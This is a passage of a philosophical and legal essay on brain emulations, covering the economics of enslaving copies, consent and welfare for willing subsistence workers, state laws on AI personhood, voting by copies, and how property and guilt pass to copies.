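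Hughes has the stronger argument in principle, since any law that makes workers better off gives criminals more to gain by breaking it. Hanson's proposal would protect emulations from kidnappers by leaving them with nothing worth stealing. But his warning is sound for a government that limits copying without also banning slavery, because the limit would make every existing captive more valuable. Hanson's survey of slavery on Overcoming Bias gives a precedent. After American law banned the import of slaves, southern owners had a strong motive to preserve the slave population they had.

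Scarce skills would also widen the gap for a while. If only one emulation had learned to run a new kind of reactor, its work might be worth thousands of dollars an hour until somebody trained a rival. Hanson wrote in 1994 that people learn most jobs mainly by working alongside others, which takes time even for fast minds. Coercion is probably a poor way to get such skilled work, but the work would be worth so much that a captor could tolerate a lot of it being done badly.

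A monopoly over one person's file could last longer. Suppose that free copies of a brilliant surgeon agree to limit their numbers and charge high fees. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that a single copy can break such an agreement by accepting lower pay or letting somebody copy it again. Captive copies can do neither, so an owner who held the only file could run a hundred surgeons, refuse to make more and keep the fees high for years. The owner would also save the surgeons' wages. The monopoly would end if the file leaked, so the owner would have a strong reason to keep the surgeons away from outsiders.

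Emulated workers would be scarcest at first, when few people had been scanned and few emulations had learned a trade. According to Hanson's 1994 article, their numbers could then grow only as fast as people arranged loans, built hardware and found work for the newcomers. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a reason for optimism about this period. He expects the first emulations to come from well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that already forbids slavery, and they would not volunteer if they expected to become slaves. But their expectations would protect them only if courts agreed that the ban on slavery covered emulations, and those with the most to gain from a different ruling would be rich. If the rich won, slavery could outlast the shortage, just as Domar thought serfdom could survive long after its original cause had gone.

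### Would anybody need emulated workers?

All of this assumes that an emulation can do work that cheaper software can't. Hanson's 1994 article explicitly considers what would happen if emulations arrived before human-level AI, and in his later book he still expected that order. In his review, Alexander objects that Hanson put human-level AI at least 400 years away by informally asking experts how much progress they had seen, and set aside surveys in which AI researchers typically expected it in less than 50. He also objects that Hanson put emulation about a century away without asking any neuroscientists. Alexander adds that engineers usually build a machine for a job before they understand how living things do it, as when the Wright brothers built an aeroplane that didn't flap its wings.

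A reader of *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* thought even brain research would favour other kinds of AI over emulations. The brain has around a hundred regions, and an emulation needs all of them to work. Engineers who understood only a few, such as those for vision and hearing, could build useful products based on them. They might improve these products until machines did every important job, without anyone emulating a whole person.

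Events so far support the objection. Software not based on brain scans already writes programs and drafts contracts, while nobody has emulated a mouse. Hanson partly foresaw this in a footnote, where he guessed that the computers of 1994 might be good enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer. The emulation in his main example is also a contract lawyer.

If other AI could do an hour of legal work for ten cents, an emulation that cost $1 an hour to run would be unprofitable as a lawyer, whether free or enslaved. Coercion would have to increase its output more than tenfold to make it profitable. Few people would enslave emulations for ordinary work, though free emulations would be unable to earn a living either. Some customers would still want a human mind, perhaps for experiments or for the company of someone who had died. Other AI might be a poor substitute for these uses, so whoever held the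 right file could again charge a high price. Competition from AI could therefore greatly reduce the number of enslaved emulations, but it would not free those still held for such uses.

Bottlenecks could keep wages high, but whether that weakens Hanson's argument by making slavery more profitable depends on what is scarce. If few people agree to be scanned, emulations earn far more than their upkeep and are worth capturing. If computer chips are scarce, wages may be high, but so is the rent on hardware. When an hour of work is worth $50 and the machine that runs the worker rents for $49, a captor gains only $1, because the rest goes to the owners of the chips.

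A shortage of factories, roads and other physical capital would lower wages instead. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if AI workers multiply much faster than the capital they work with, each additional worker adds less to output. The article is about human wages, but emulated workers would face the same problem. If an hour of an emulation's work were worth less than the hardware cost of running it for that hour, slaveholders would save money by switching their captives off. Free emulations would have to live on savings or run more slowly. Hanson regards running more slowly as a way for the poorest to cut their costs and stay free.

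## Would willing workers on subsistence wages be slaves?

Employers who copied only people who love their work might never need to threaten anyone. Suppose Ruth, an emulated tax adviser, is one of them. She finds tax law absorbing, will work for whatever it costs to run her, and considers deletion no worse than forgetting a day. A firm gives her a holiday and a good night's sleep, then saves her file. Every morning it starts a thousand copies from that file. Each copy advises clients for ten hours and earns just enough to pay for its hardware. In the evening the firm deletes it. Ruth agreed to this beforehand, and her copies are cheerful.

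### Lives that last a day

Short lives would save money, because an emulated brain still gets tired and a sleeping worker takes up hardware. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day. The hospital lets her emulation sleep once and saves a copy of it in its rested state. When a working copy begins to tire, it finishes its current operation, and then the hospital deletes it and starts another. Holidays could be just as cheap. One emulation goes on holiday every day, and each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it and deletes them after 24 hours of work. Each worker remembers constant holidays, but 99.9% of the emulations are working at any moment.

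Ending each copy after a day's work suits jobs in which little carries over to the next day. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on advanced AI, Bostrom suggests that a trained customer service agent might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but someone who forgot each day's work overnight couldn't write a book. He expects employers to train a few agents for years and then make millions of copies of the best. A typical copy would wake up remembering that it had graduated at the top of its class, had a holiday and heard a rousing speech. It wouldn't worry much about ending that evening, because employers would have selected for that attitude.

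Alexander reports that Hanson expects emulations to be relaxed about deletion. If a thousand other copies of a person exist, going to sleep and not waking up might feel like handing over to another version of oneself. Alexander thinks it hardly matters whether this is true, because people who believe it will volunteer for jobs that end in deletion. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that deleting a copy outright destroys a person, which common-sense morality usually treats as a serious wrong. They doubt that backups would solve the problem, since someone would have to make sure the backups were never destroyed either.

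Some copies might retire instead. Alexander describes a lottery in which thousands of copies pool their savings and, on retirement day, all but one disappear. A copy could also retire alone by running slowly. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which is what $10 earns in a year at 1% interest. The copy could live on its savings indefinitely, but would experience only about a week every twenty years.

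### Does it matter who owns them?

Bostrom doubts that much depends on whether such workers are slaves or employees. A slave's owner pays only for upkeep, and an employee on subsistence wages spends everything on it, so both end up with the bare necessities. Even a law that raised wages might not help, because investors could copy people who would gladly hand the extra money back. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, says he worries that such minds might be much like slaves without literally being slaves, and that employers might select them for liking it.

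One commenter there found the idea of workers who donate their wages fanciful. But investors would need only one such person to copy for each kind of job. Another commenter pointed out that workers on subsistence wages have almost nothing to donate. Bostrom's point about donors therefore matters mainly where a law or a shortage keeps wages above subsistence.

A third commenter, apparently Hanson since the next reader calls him Robin, objected that having a low wage is "just not like being a slave". He wrote that most people who ever lived were poor, but a typical poor person did not live like a slave. The next reader asked what the difference was, since poor people also do work they hate to survive, and slaves in many societies had better housing. Hanson replied that most poor people in history had not worked for an employer.

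A better reply is that a poor employee can refuse. If Ruth were free and her firm began to hurt her, she could take the same wage somewhere else. If tax advisers became scarce, she would get the extra money, which an owner would otherwise keep. Bostrom compares what the two workers can buy, but not what other people are allowed to do to them. Still, the right to look for another job is of little use to a copy with no savings and ten hours to live. Somebody would have to pay for its hardware while it looked.

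### What competition could take away

Alexander worries that people could lose much of what makes life worth living without missing it. He admits that a world where everyone enjoys working 18 hours a day, because employers selected people who do, is hard to object to on utilitarian grounds, which count only happiness. But he compares that world to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a comfortable society that most readers find horrifying. He would defend his own values even if they are arbitrary.

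Alexander expects competition to go further once employers can edit minds. Hanson suggests that many productive emulations might accept changes that suppress sexual desire. Alexander thinks employers would also give workers the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, targeting only the parts of the brain that control attention, so that their minds could not wander. An employer might even control a worker's reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure and motivation. Alexander regards this as more abject than slavery, because the worker might never want to think about anything except the task.

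In the most extreme case, he imagines a battery company that replaces its staff, its inventor and its chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms lend it money, and its batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to similar companies. The economy keeps growing, but nobody in it wants anything for its own sake. Bostrom similarly fears that emulations might hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, their talking and finally their deciding, until no distinct people remained. If that happened, there might be nobody left to enslave.

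Alexander also points out that copying weakens the protection people get when others refuse bad terms. A firm that needs a thousand human advisers has to offer terms that a thousand different people will accept. A firm that can copy needs only one person to accept, so if 99% of people find a job horrifying, it can copy somebody from the other 1%. The same process lowers both wages and the standard of treatment.

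In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that emulations may be somewhat more submissive and devoted to work than people today, but he finds the extreme versions implausible. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have done. People can evidently adapt to a great deal and still be recognisably human. But nobody could edit those workers' brains, so this history is a better guide to what employers could achieve by choosing people than by altering them.

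### Would the lives be worth having?

In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that almost all humans earned near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion people still do. He adds that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, sickness or grime, and that poverty would be less humiliating where nearly everyone was poor. Caplan replies that middle-class parents whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would feel worse if they were told that almost every animal had shared this fate.

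Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that calling something "worth remembering" is not the same as telling people not to worry. In a later reply about *The Age of Em*, Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He accused Hanson of routinely presenting the emulations' world favourably, then insisting when criticised that he was only describing it.

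Caplan is right that a misfortune doesn't become milder by being common. *What do poor people think about poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2017) cites surveys showing that people living in poverty don't romanticize it as some others do. But an emulation would escape the hunger and disease that make human poverty harsh. Caplan's comparison also assumes that the child could have had a richer life. For Ruth's thousandth copy, the alternative might be never to exist. Hanson therefore asks people to look at such lives from the inside before rejecting them, as parents should study their children's lives before disowning them.

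However, it is uncertain how the copies would feel. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, notes that splendid virtual surroundings would be cheap, but he thinks they would not determine how the emulations felt. Owners could adjust moods directly, and profit-seeking owners would choose whichever mood produced the most work. The emulations might live in something close to paradise if that mood were joyful eagerness, but their lives could be worse than those of the poor in the past if it were an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

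Most people today say in surveys that they are fairly happy, averaging 3.1 worldwide on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom doesn't find this very reassuring, because cheerfulness may have evolved to impress other people and might not make anyone work better. Choosing willing workers would not remove the risk of unhappiness either, since people often volunteer for work that makes them anxious. He suggests letting emulations choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing.

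A good life would not show that a worker was free. Many people born into slavery would never have existed without it, and some were glad to be alive, but their owners still wronged them. Bradley and Saad quote a similar point from Schwitzgebel, who says he could not excuse punching a colleague by saying he had once supported a large pay rise for her. Bostrom agrees that the outcome could be deeply objectionable even if every worker were constantly pleased with it.

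### Can Ruth agree on behalf of her copies?

The firm could point to Ruth's signature, but her copies did not exist when she signed. If each copy is a new person, her signature does not bind it, just as a mother's signature does not bind her future daughter to a job. If each copy is Ruth, then she has contracted herself into slavery by signing away her right to leave.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a contract can be valid. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that it cannot, because we respect people's choices about their own lives to protect their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all future use of it. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. But his view supports the firm only if the copies are the same person as Ruth, because it does not let anyone sell someone else.

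A copy that remembers agreeing has a better claim to have agreed than a daughter does. It wakes up with Ruth's reasons as well as her memories, and would probably sign again if the firm asked. The signature is therefore good evidence of what the copy wants when it wakes. But by the afternoon its wishes may have changed because it has made a friend or had an idea it would like to pursue, and its memory of agreeing will not help it if the firm refuses to listen. Someone who loses the retirement lottery could have the same problem on the day of the draw.

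In Alexander's holiday scheme, the workers would have misleading memories of what they had agreed to. The emulation that agrees each morning spends the day on holiday, and the copies that do the work never tell it what the work was like. Every worker therefore remembers agreeing many times and getting a holiday each time. An employer who wanted informed consent would have to let some of the working copies live on and report to the others.

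Some people would too readily agree to be copied. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* thought it would be easy to find people who would consent with almost no promises about how the copies would be treated. The obvious candidates were egoists who didn't identify with their copies. Destructive scanning should deter them, since an egoist gains nothing by dying so that someone else can work. But an egoist who was already an emulation could sell further copies at no risk to himself. Each copy would also be an egoist, bound by a deal for which someone else was paid.

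### Designing people to serve

Ruth loved tax law before any firm copied her, but for jobs that nobody loves, employers might try to create the motivation themselves. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company named OpenMind builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. When she has unwanted thoughts, automated systems induce stress or fear until she stops having them. The engineers erase her memories, deceive her about whether she is in a test and give her an aversion to examining her own values. By the time they allow customers limited access to her, she has lived through more than ten million subjective years. She does many office jobs best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

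Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to identify ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while making such a mind safe and useful, including deception, confinement and exploitation. They do not present it as a forecast. OpenMind might ensure that Emma would say she was happy to file taxes, but they think she would still be exploited, because the company controls her completely and shaped the attitudes that make her approve.

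Bradley and Saad discuss the philosopher Steve Petersen's argument that it is permissible to create artificial people who want above all to serve. Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic" that makes such people to order at the press of a button. His view has some plausibility, since nobody chooses the desires they start life with, and these servants would get what they most wanted.

Schwitzgebel and Garza test the idea with Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers give it a deep desire to dive into the Sun and send back data. It enjoys the dive intensely and believes it has freely chosen to die this way. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial enough, the probe would lack self-respect, and its makers would have acted wrongly in designing it that way. By this standard, Ruth's job looks bad if her copies die every evening for the sake of tax returns, but much better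 if the copies are right that they lose only a day's memories.

Bradley and Saad add that willing servants may never get the chance to reflect on their values and change them. They also doubt that OpenMind could justify Emma's treatment by getting her consent:

- Emma cannot consent to the process that produces her consent, because it has to begin before she is able to agree to anything. They call this the start-up problem.
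- Her consent would not be informed, since the company's safety tests depend on deceiving her.
- The treatment would harm her mainly for the benefit of others, so the evidence that she had agreed would need to be especially strong, as it must be for someone who gives a kidney to a stranger.
- Her mind keeps changing during the process, so agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee agreement at the next.

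These are strong objections to manufacturing willing workers, but they apply less to selecting people who are already willing. Ruth had decades to form and question her values, and nobody shaped her for the job. The firm chose her because she would say yes, but ordinary employers also prefer applicants who want the work.

Resets make this difference less clear. Bostrom suggests that employers might frequently reset emulations in sensitive jobs so that they have no time to develop subversive plans. Ruth's copies never have more than ten hours to reconsider. She might have grown tired of tax law after another year, but no copy lives that long. The firm could keep her permanently willing by restarting her every morning, without editing anything.

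### Three standards for Ruth's job

People who ask whether Ruth's copies are slaves may be applying different standards. One is consent, which requires that the copies agreed to the arrangement and still agree. Another is welfare, which requires that their lives go well. The third is freedom from another's arbitrary power. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition argue that the slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could do so whenever he liked. Small changes to Ruth's job separate the three standards:

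| Version of Ruth's job | Consent | Welfare | Freedom from arbitrary power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm ignores copies that ask to stop | Met until a copy changes its mind | Met while the copy is content | Not met |
| The firm lets copies stop and retire, but could end this policy at any time | Met | Met | Not met |
| The law guarantees that copies can stop and retire | Met | Met | Met |
| The firm edits a reluctant Ruth until she loves tax law, and won't let her leave | Not met | Met | Not met |
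| The law protects the copies, but they find the work miserable and need the money | Met, though poverty weakens it | Not met | Met |

Welfare is the poorest guide to whether someone is a slave, although it matters a great deal for other reasons. Judged by welfare, the treatment of the edited Ruth, whom the firm has altered against her will, is acceptable, while that of the miserable Ruth, who is poor but can leave, is not. Consent is a better test for the edited Ruth. In the first version, however, the result depends on whether her agreement in the morning still counts in the afternoon, and a supporter of slavery contracts would say that it does.

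The standard of arbitrary power explains why the first version is wrong even when no copy asks to stop. The copies are still in virtual slavery, because they could not refuse if they wanted to. This standard is stricter than the definition of virtual slavery. The second version also fails it, even though the firm does let copies go, because their freedom depends on the firm's goodwill. By this standard, very few emulations will be free without legal protection, since nearly all will run on somebody else's machine.

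If Ruth's copies are as willing as the firm believes, letting them leave should cost it little. At Alexander's illustrative prices, running a thousand copies for ten hours costs about $114. If one copy asked to stop and the firm gave it $10 for a slow retirement, that day's hardware bill would rise by about 9%. But where wages barely cover running costs, a rival that deleted its unwilling copies could undercut the firm. An employer that wanted to let its copies leave might therefore be unable to afford it unless the law required every firm to do the same.

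## What rights would the law give to people who can be copied?

No court has yet had to decide the legal status of a human emulation. When the first one started running, judges would have to apply existing laws on death, inheritance, contract and slavery, and under most of them the emulation would be someone's property.

### One person's scan under present law

Suppose Helen, an architect in California, is dying of cancer and pays a company to scan her brain and run an emulation of it. The scanning destroys the brain, so the company waits until a doctor has declared her dead. If the technicians started earlier, prosecutors could charge them with homicide, even though she had asked them to.

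Most American states define death much as a model law from the early 1980s does. A person is dead when their breathing and circulation, or all the functions of their entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. An emulation might reproduce the functions of Helen's brain on a computer, but her own brain would never work again, so she would be legally dead. Her marriage would end, and her house would go to her heirs.

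Helen might prefer to leave the house to her emulation. Kamil Muzyka's *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2013) discusses whether an emulation should inherit its original's property. At present it could not, because only a legal person can own anything. Helen could instead leave money in a trust that required a human trustee to spend it on hardware for the emulation. People already set up such trusts for their pets, and many states allow them for other purposes that benefit no particular human, though often for only 21 years. After that, her emulation would need another source of money.

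The file itself would come under the company's terms of service. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin discuss such a contract in the Amazon comedy series *Upload*, where a company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a virtual world. The hero, Nathan, accepts its terms while dying. From then on he cannot work, sign contracts or own property. His girlfriend controls what he buys, wears and eats, and whoever pays for an account can have the person in it frozen, altered or deleted. Marinotti and Lubin call this a virtual form of servitude, and argue that copyright and contract law could produce it without anyone intending to.

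They point out that Californian courts will enforce a standard-form contract between very unequal parties unless its terms are also overly harsh or one-sided. Courts in the series don't regard emulations as people, so they don't see the terms as harsh to anyone. A real judge might have more reason to object, because Californian courts consider whether a contract was unconscionable when the parties made it, and Helen was then a living person. Her executor could argue that no dying patient should have to accept such terms. But if the executor won, the court might only return the file to her estate, and her children would then own it.

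The argument about copyright is weaker. In the series, Horizen owns everything its emulations create. Marinotti and Lubin compare this with a 2020 case in which a Shenzhen court gave the Chinese company Tencent the rights to stories that its Dreamwriter program had produced. But the US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and a work without a human author has no copyright. If Helen's emulation didn't count as human, anyone could copy the buildings it designed. Horizen could still make money by keeping each design secret until a client paid for it.

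Criminal law would protect the company's interest in the file, so a stranger who stole or erased it could go to prison. If the company itself erased the file, it would probably face, at worst, a claim from her executor for breach of contract.

### Would the ban on slavery apply?

The Thirteenth Amendment provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States", except as punishment for a crime. It doesn't specify whom it protects. The animal rights group PETA tested this by suing SeaWorld on behalf of five captive orcas. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, holding that the amendment protects only humans. PETA's lawyers, Kerr, Bernstein and colleagues (2013), replied in *A Slave by Any Other Name Is Still a Slave* that the amendment bans slavery as a practice, whether or not the victims are human.

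An emulation would have a better case than an orca, because it would remember being an American citizen. Its owner could not win just by proving ownership, since the people freed by the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865 had also been legal property. But a judge who relied on the meaning of "slavery" in 1865 might decide that the word applied only to human beings, and that a computer program is not a human being. The outcome of Caplan's bet that the United States would not extend the amendment to AIs could therefore depend on how judges interpret "slavery".

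Human rights documents leave a similar gap. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of "a person" over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that "no one" shall be held in slavery and that everyone has the right to recognition as a person before the law. This wording was meant to stop governments from treating some human beings as non-persons. But the Declaration's first article says that "all human beings are born free", and an emulation would have to persuade a court that it was a human being.

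### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have already passed laws that bear on this question, mostly without considering emulations. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces how Idaho and Utah came to ban legal personhood for AI, animals and nature. The Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho House passed the ban by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5 (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022). Utah followed in 2024 with a bill that its sponsor, Walt Brooks, said "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it".

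| State | Position in 2026 | Wording that matters most | Would it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | No personhood for "artificial intelligence" or "inanimate objects" | Probably, but the section defines neither term |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | No public body may "grant" or "recognize" legal personhood in either | Probably, and with fewer ways around it |
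| Tennessee | Became law in April 2026 | "Person" does not include "a software program" or "any type of machine" | Almost certainly |
| Ohio | Bill in a House committee in August 2026 | AI includes software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" | Yes, if it passes |

Under the Idaho law, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, the listed things shall not be "granted" personhood. Helen's emulation could argue that it is not artificial intelligence, because nobody designed its intelligence. It could also argue that it is not asking to be granted personhood, because it is Helen and has been a person all along. The second argument would be harder to make in Utah, where the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts and lawmakers from either granting or recognising personhood in AI. The emulation could still deny being AI or an inanimate object, and its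 ability to argue in court would make it hard to describe as inanimate.

Utah's statute also defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that elsewhere in its code, the state treats unborn and born persons as having an equal right to life. Utah's lawmakers evidently connect personhood with human biology, so an emulation could not expect to persuade them by showing how well it thinks.

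Tennessee's law is simpler. FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, describes it as clarifying what "person" means in the state's code, and records that the House passed it 93 to 2. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the original bill would also have defined "human being", "life" and "natural person". The enacted version governs how judges read existing statutes but forbids nothing. Tennessee could later give emulations particular rights by naming them in a new law.

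The Ohio bill goes much further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. Among other things, they could not marry, own property or run a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Whatever an emulation earned would belong to the person responsible for running it. Owners would also have to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over any system that might affect people's welfare or property. This rule is sensible for software that approves loans, but it might make an owner negligent for letting Helen's emulation leave. The bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

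A company might offer a way around some of these laws. Idaho's ban expressly preserves the legal status of corporations, and Utah's list leaves them out. Linda Halsey, a legal writer whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the existence of AI-operated corporations. A friend of Helen's could set up a company to own her file and hardware, then follow her emulation's advice on how to run it, though the emulation would still have to trust whoever owned the shares. Ohio's bill would make this arrangement harder by barring AI systems from serving as directors or managers.

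The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted such laws. But that count includes North Dakota, where, as Liebman explains, lawmakers removed the ban from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person". It also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, two months after it became law. Oklahoma's House voted for a ban by 94 to 2, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* has nearly the same list as Utah's law, including atmospheric gases and weather. Washington's bill appeared three months after voters in one city gave legal rights to a river. A judge could use this history to argue that legislators never meant to exclude a former human being, though this would help little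 where the wording was clear.

Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, runs an organisation called The Harder Problem. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that none of the laws expires or provides for scientific review. He suggests that they lapse after ten years unless lawmakers renew them. A finding by a scientific body such as the National Academies could also force an earlier review. Rost goes too far when he says the laws settle the question permanently, because any legislature can repeal what an earlier one passed. But emulations without votes would have to win repeal while their owners lobbied against it. If the laws had an expiry date, the owners would have to persuade lawmakers to renew them.

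Courts could also strike down a ban. In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, and that they were asking a judge to make policy. The case was still pending in June 2026. Under current rules only a legal person has standing, so an emulation would need a human or a company to challenge the law on its behalf.

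### Would a million copies have a million votes?

Suppose a legislature recognised emulations as full citizens. At the running cost of $1 an hour assumed earlier, Helen's emulation could start a million copies, have them all vote and stop them within an hour, for about $1 million. If voters had to live in the state for 30 days first, the bill would rise to $720 million. Running the copies at a hundredth of normal speed for the month would cut it to $7.2 million.

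Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. Society could change the rule by giving each original a single vote that all the copies share. That would stop Helen's emulation from packing an election with copies of itself. But copies that had lived apart for thirty years might support different parties, and each could reasonably complain that it had only a millionth of a vote.

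The law might make a copy wait 18 years before voting, as a newborn child does. It would need to specify calendar years, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed lives through 18 years in less than a week. Even then, a political party could create copies at least 18 years before an election and run them slowly until they could vote.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them. But this would penalise the copies for someone else's crime. For example, a kidnapped emulation would lose part of its vote because its kidnapper had copied it.

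Giving the vote to emulations that could not leave their owners would make them worse off, because their owners would gain most of the power. A secret ballot protects ordinary employees because the boss can't see how they voted. An owner could read an emulation's memory of voting, or start a copy the day before, ask it how it meant to vote and delete it. The Constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when allocating seats in Congress, which gave slaveholders more power and the slaves none. Emulations would therefore need the right to leave before they got the vote.

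### Who pays to keep everyone running?

A right not to be deleted would require someone to pay to keep the emulation running, which at $1 an hour comes to $8,760 a year. Suppose the state had to pay this for every emulation, and that one emulation and all its copies each made another copy every month. After a year there would be 4,096 of them, costing $36 million a year, and after 20 months there would be about a million, costing $9 billion a year.

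Bostrom and Shulman think that a universal safety net, such as a basic income, would need limits on reproduction in the short run if it included digital minds. For humans, they think the problem arises only in the very long run, because biological populations take decades to double. Liebman similarly worries that giving rights to billions of new entities under corporate or government control could skew elections and drain resources, though he also writes that creating billions of sentient beings for servitude and suffering would be a moral atrocity.

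The law could instead charge whoever makes a copy. At 3% interest, a deposit of $292,000 would pay for one emulation to run at normal speed indefinitely. A deposit of $292 would pay for only a thousandth of that speed, which some copies might choose in retirement. That life could be lonely. If Helen's daughter visited, Helen's emulation would take nearly three hours to say a sentence that normally takes ten seconds.

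Sandberg has asked how fast an emulation should be entitled to run. A right to normal speed would let emulations hold jobs and keep their friends, but it would cost a thousand times as much as a right to run slowly. If copiers had to pay this for each copy, only the rich could make copies. The resulting shortage of emulations would also keep wages above subsistence, which would give criminals more to gain from copying people illegally. Hanson warned that minimum wages would have the same effect.

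Storage would be cheaper still, because a paused emulation uses no processing time. Bostrom and Shulman propose saving the states of early AI systems so that society can compensate them later, once it is safe to do so. A legislature could do the same for emulations by requiring bankrupt hosts to transfer the emulations' files to a public archive. This would be much better than deletion for people who were eventually restarted, but it would do very little for them if the archive had no plan to restart them.

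Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to use calendar time or the emulation's subjective time for other purposes. If a ten-year prison sentence were measured in subjective time, an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would serve it in under four days, while one running at a thousandth of normal speed would take ten thousand calendar years. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to computing speed, so it seems right to measure punishment and working hours in subjective time. Calendar time makes more sense for patents and loans, which affect other people.

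### Does a right to have children include a right to copy?

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives adults the right to found a family. For emulations, this could become a right to make an unlimited number of adults, ready to work and vote immediately. Bostrom and Shulman argue that reproductive freedom would have to adapt. Parents usually love their children, but a firm that makes digital minds for profit may not care about them. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives.

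They don't think consent would be enough. One unusually compliant person could agree to be copied again and again, as Ruth's employer might want, and the copies could become an enormous exploited underclass. But a regulator who could forbid such copying would have to decide which lives were good enough to begin. Hanson thinks lives on subsistence wages can be well worth living, so he would allow many that James Hughes, his opponent on minimum wages, would probably forbid.

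A right not to be copied is easier to defend. It would let each emulation veto new copies of its file, and the public would pay only for enforcement. But if one of Helen's copies wanted to make more and another didn't, lawmakers would have to decide whether both needed to agree. Requiring unanimity would protect the reluctant copy, since every new copy would share its memories and secrets.

### Dividing property, debts and guilt

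Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, proposes in *Virtually Human* (2014) that a person and their digital copy share one legal identity. This would solve several of Helen's problems. She would not have legally died, so her emulation would keep her house, her marriage and her single vote. However, her children would never inherit. The proposal also works badly when the two versions disagree. If Helen were alive and had an emulation, either could sell the house without asking the other, and each would be liable for what the other signed.

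If copies are separate people, the law has to specify who gets the original's possessions and debts. In Hanson's 1994 example, a new copy starts with no possessions. That rule is simple, but it would invite fraud if the copy also started with no debts. An emulation that owed $1 million could give its remaining money to a new copy and have itself deleted. Dividing both possessions and debts equally would prevent this, but someone who made 999 copies would keep only a thousandth of what they owned.

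Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies could hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, for example in intellectual property or reputation. They compare this to holding a woman of fifty responsible for what she did at thirty, even though she may resemble her younger self less than two recent copies resemble each other.

The law could reasonably hold a copy responsible for crimes the original committed before the copying, but not for later ones. Suppose an emulation commits fraud and then makes ten copies. All eleven remember planning it, and if only one were punishable, criminals would copy themselves to escape. A copy made before the fraud is innocent, even if it might have done the same. Punishing all eleven is harder to justify, because each would serve a sentence meant for one person. A court might split a fine among them but could not easily split a prison term.

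### Do identical copies count twice?

Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. If they are right, torturing two identical copies is twice as bad as torturing one. Bostrom defended this view in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) against the alternative that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience.

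Counting identical runs as a single experience has a disturbing consequence. Someone who had already tortured one emulation could run the same program on a second machine without adding any suffering. If the universe is so large that it contains exact duplicates of everybody, nothing anyone did on Earth would add any suffering either. But counting every run separately also has strange results. Some computers perform each calculation on two processors to catch errors. An emulation on such a machine would presumably have every headache twice, and its owner could halve the pain by switching off the spare processor.

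Courts would seldom need to settle this, because copies stop being identical as soon as different things happen to them. Ruth's thousand copies meet different clients every morning, so by lunchtime their experiences differ, and anyone who hurt all of them would be hurting a thousand different minds.

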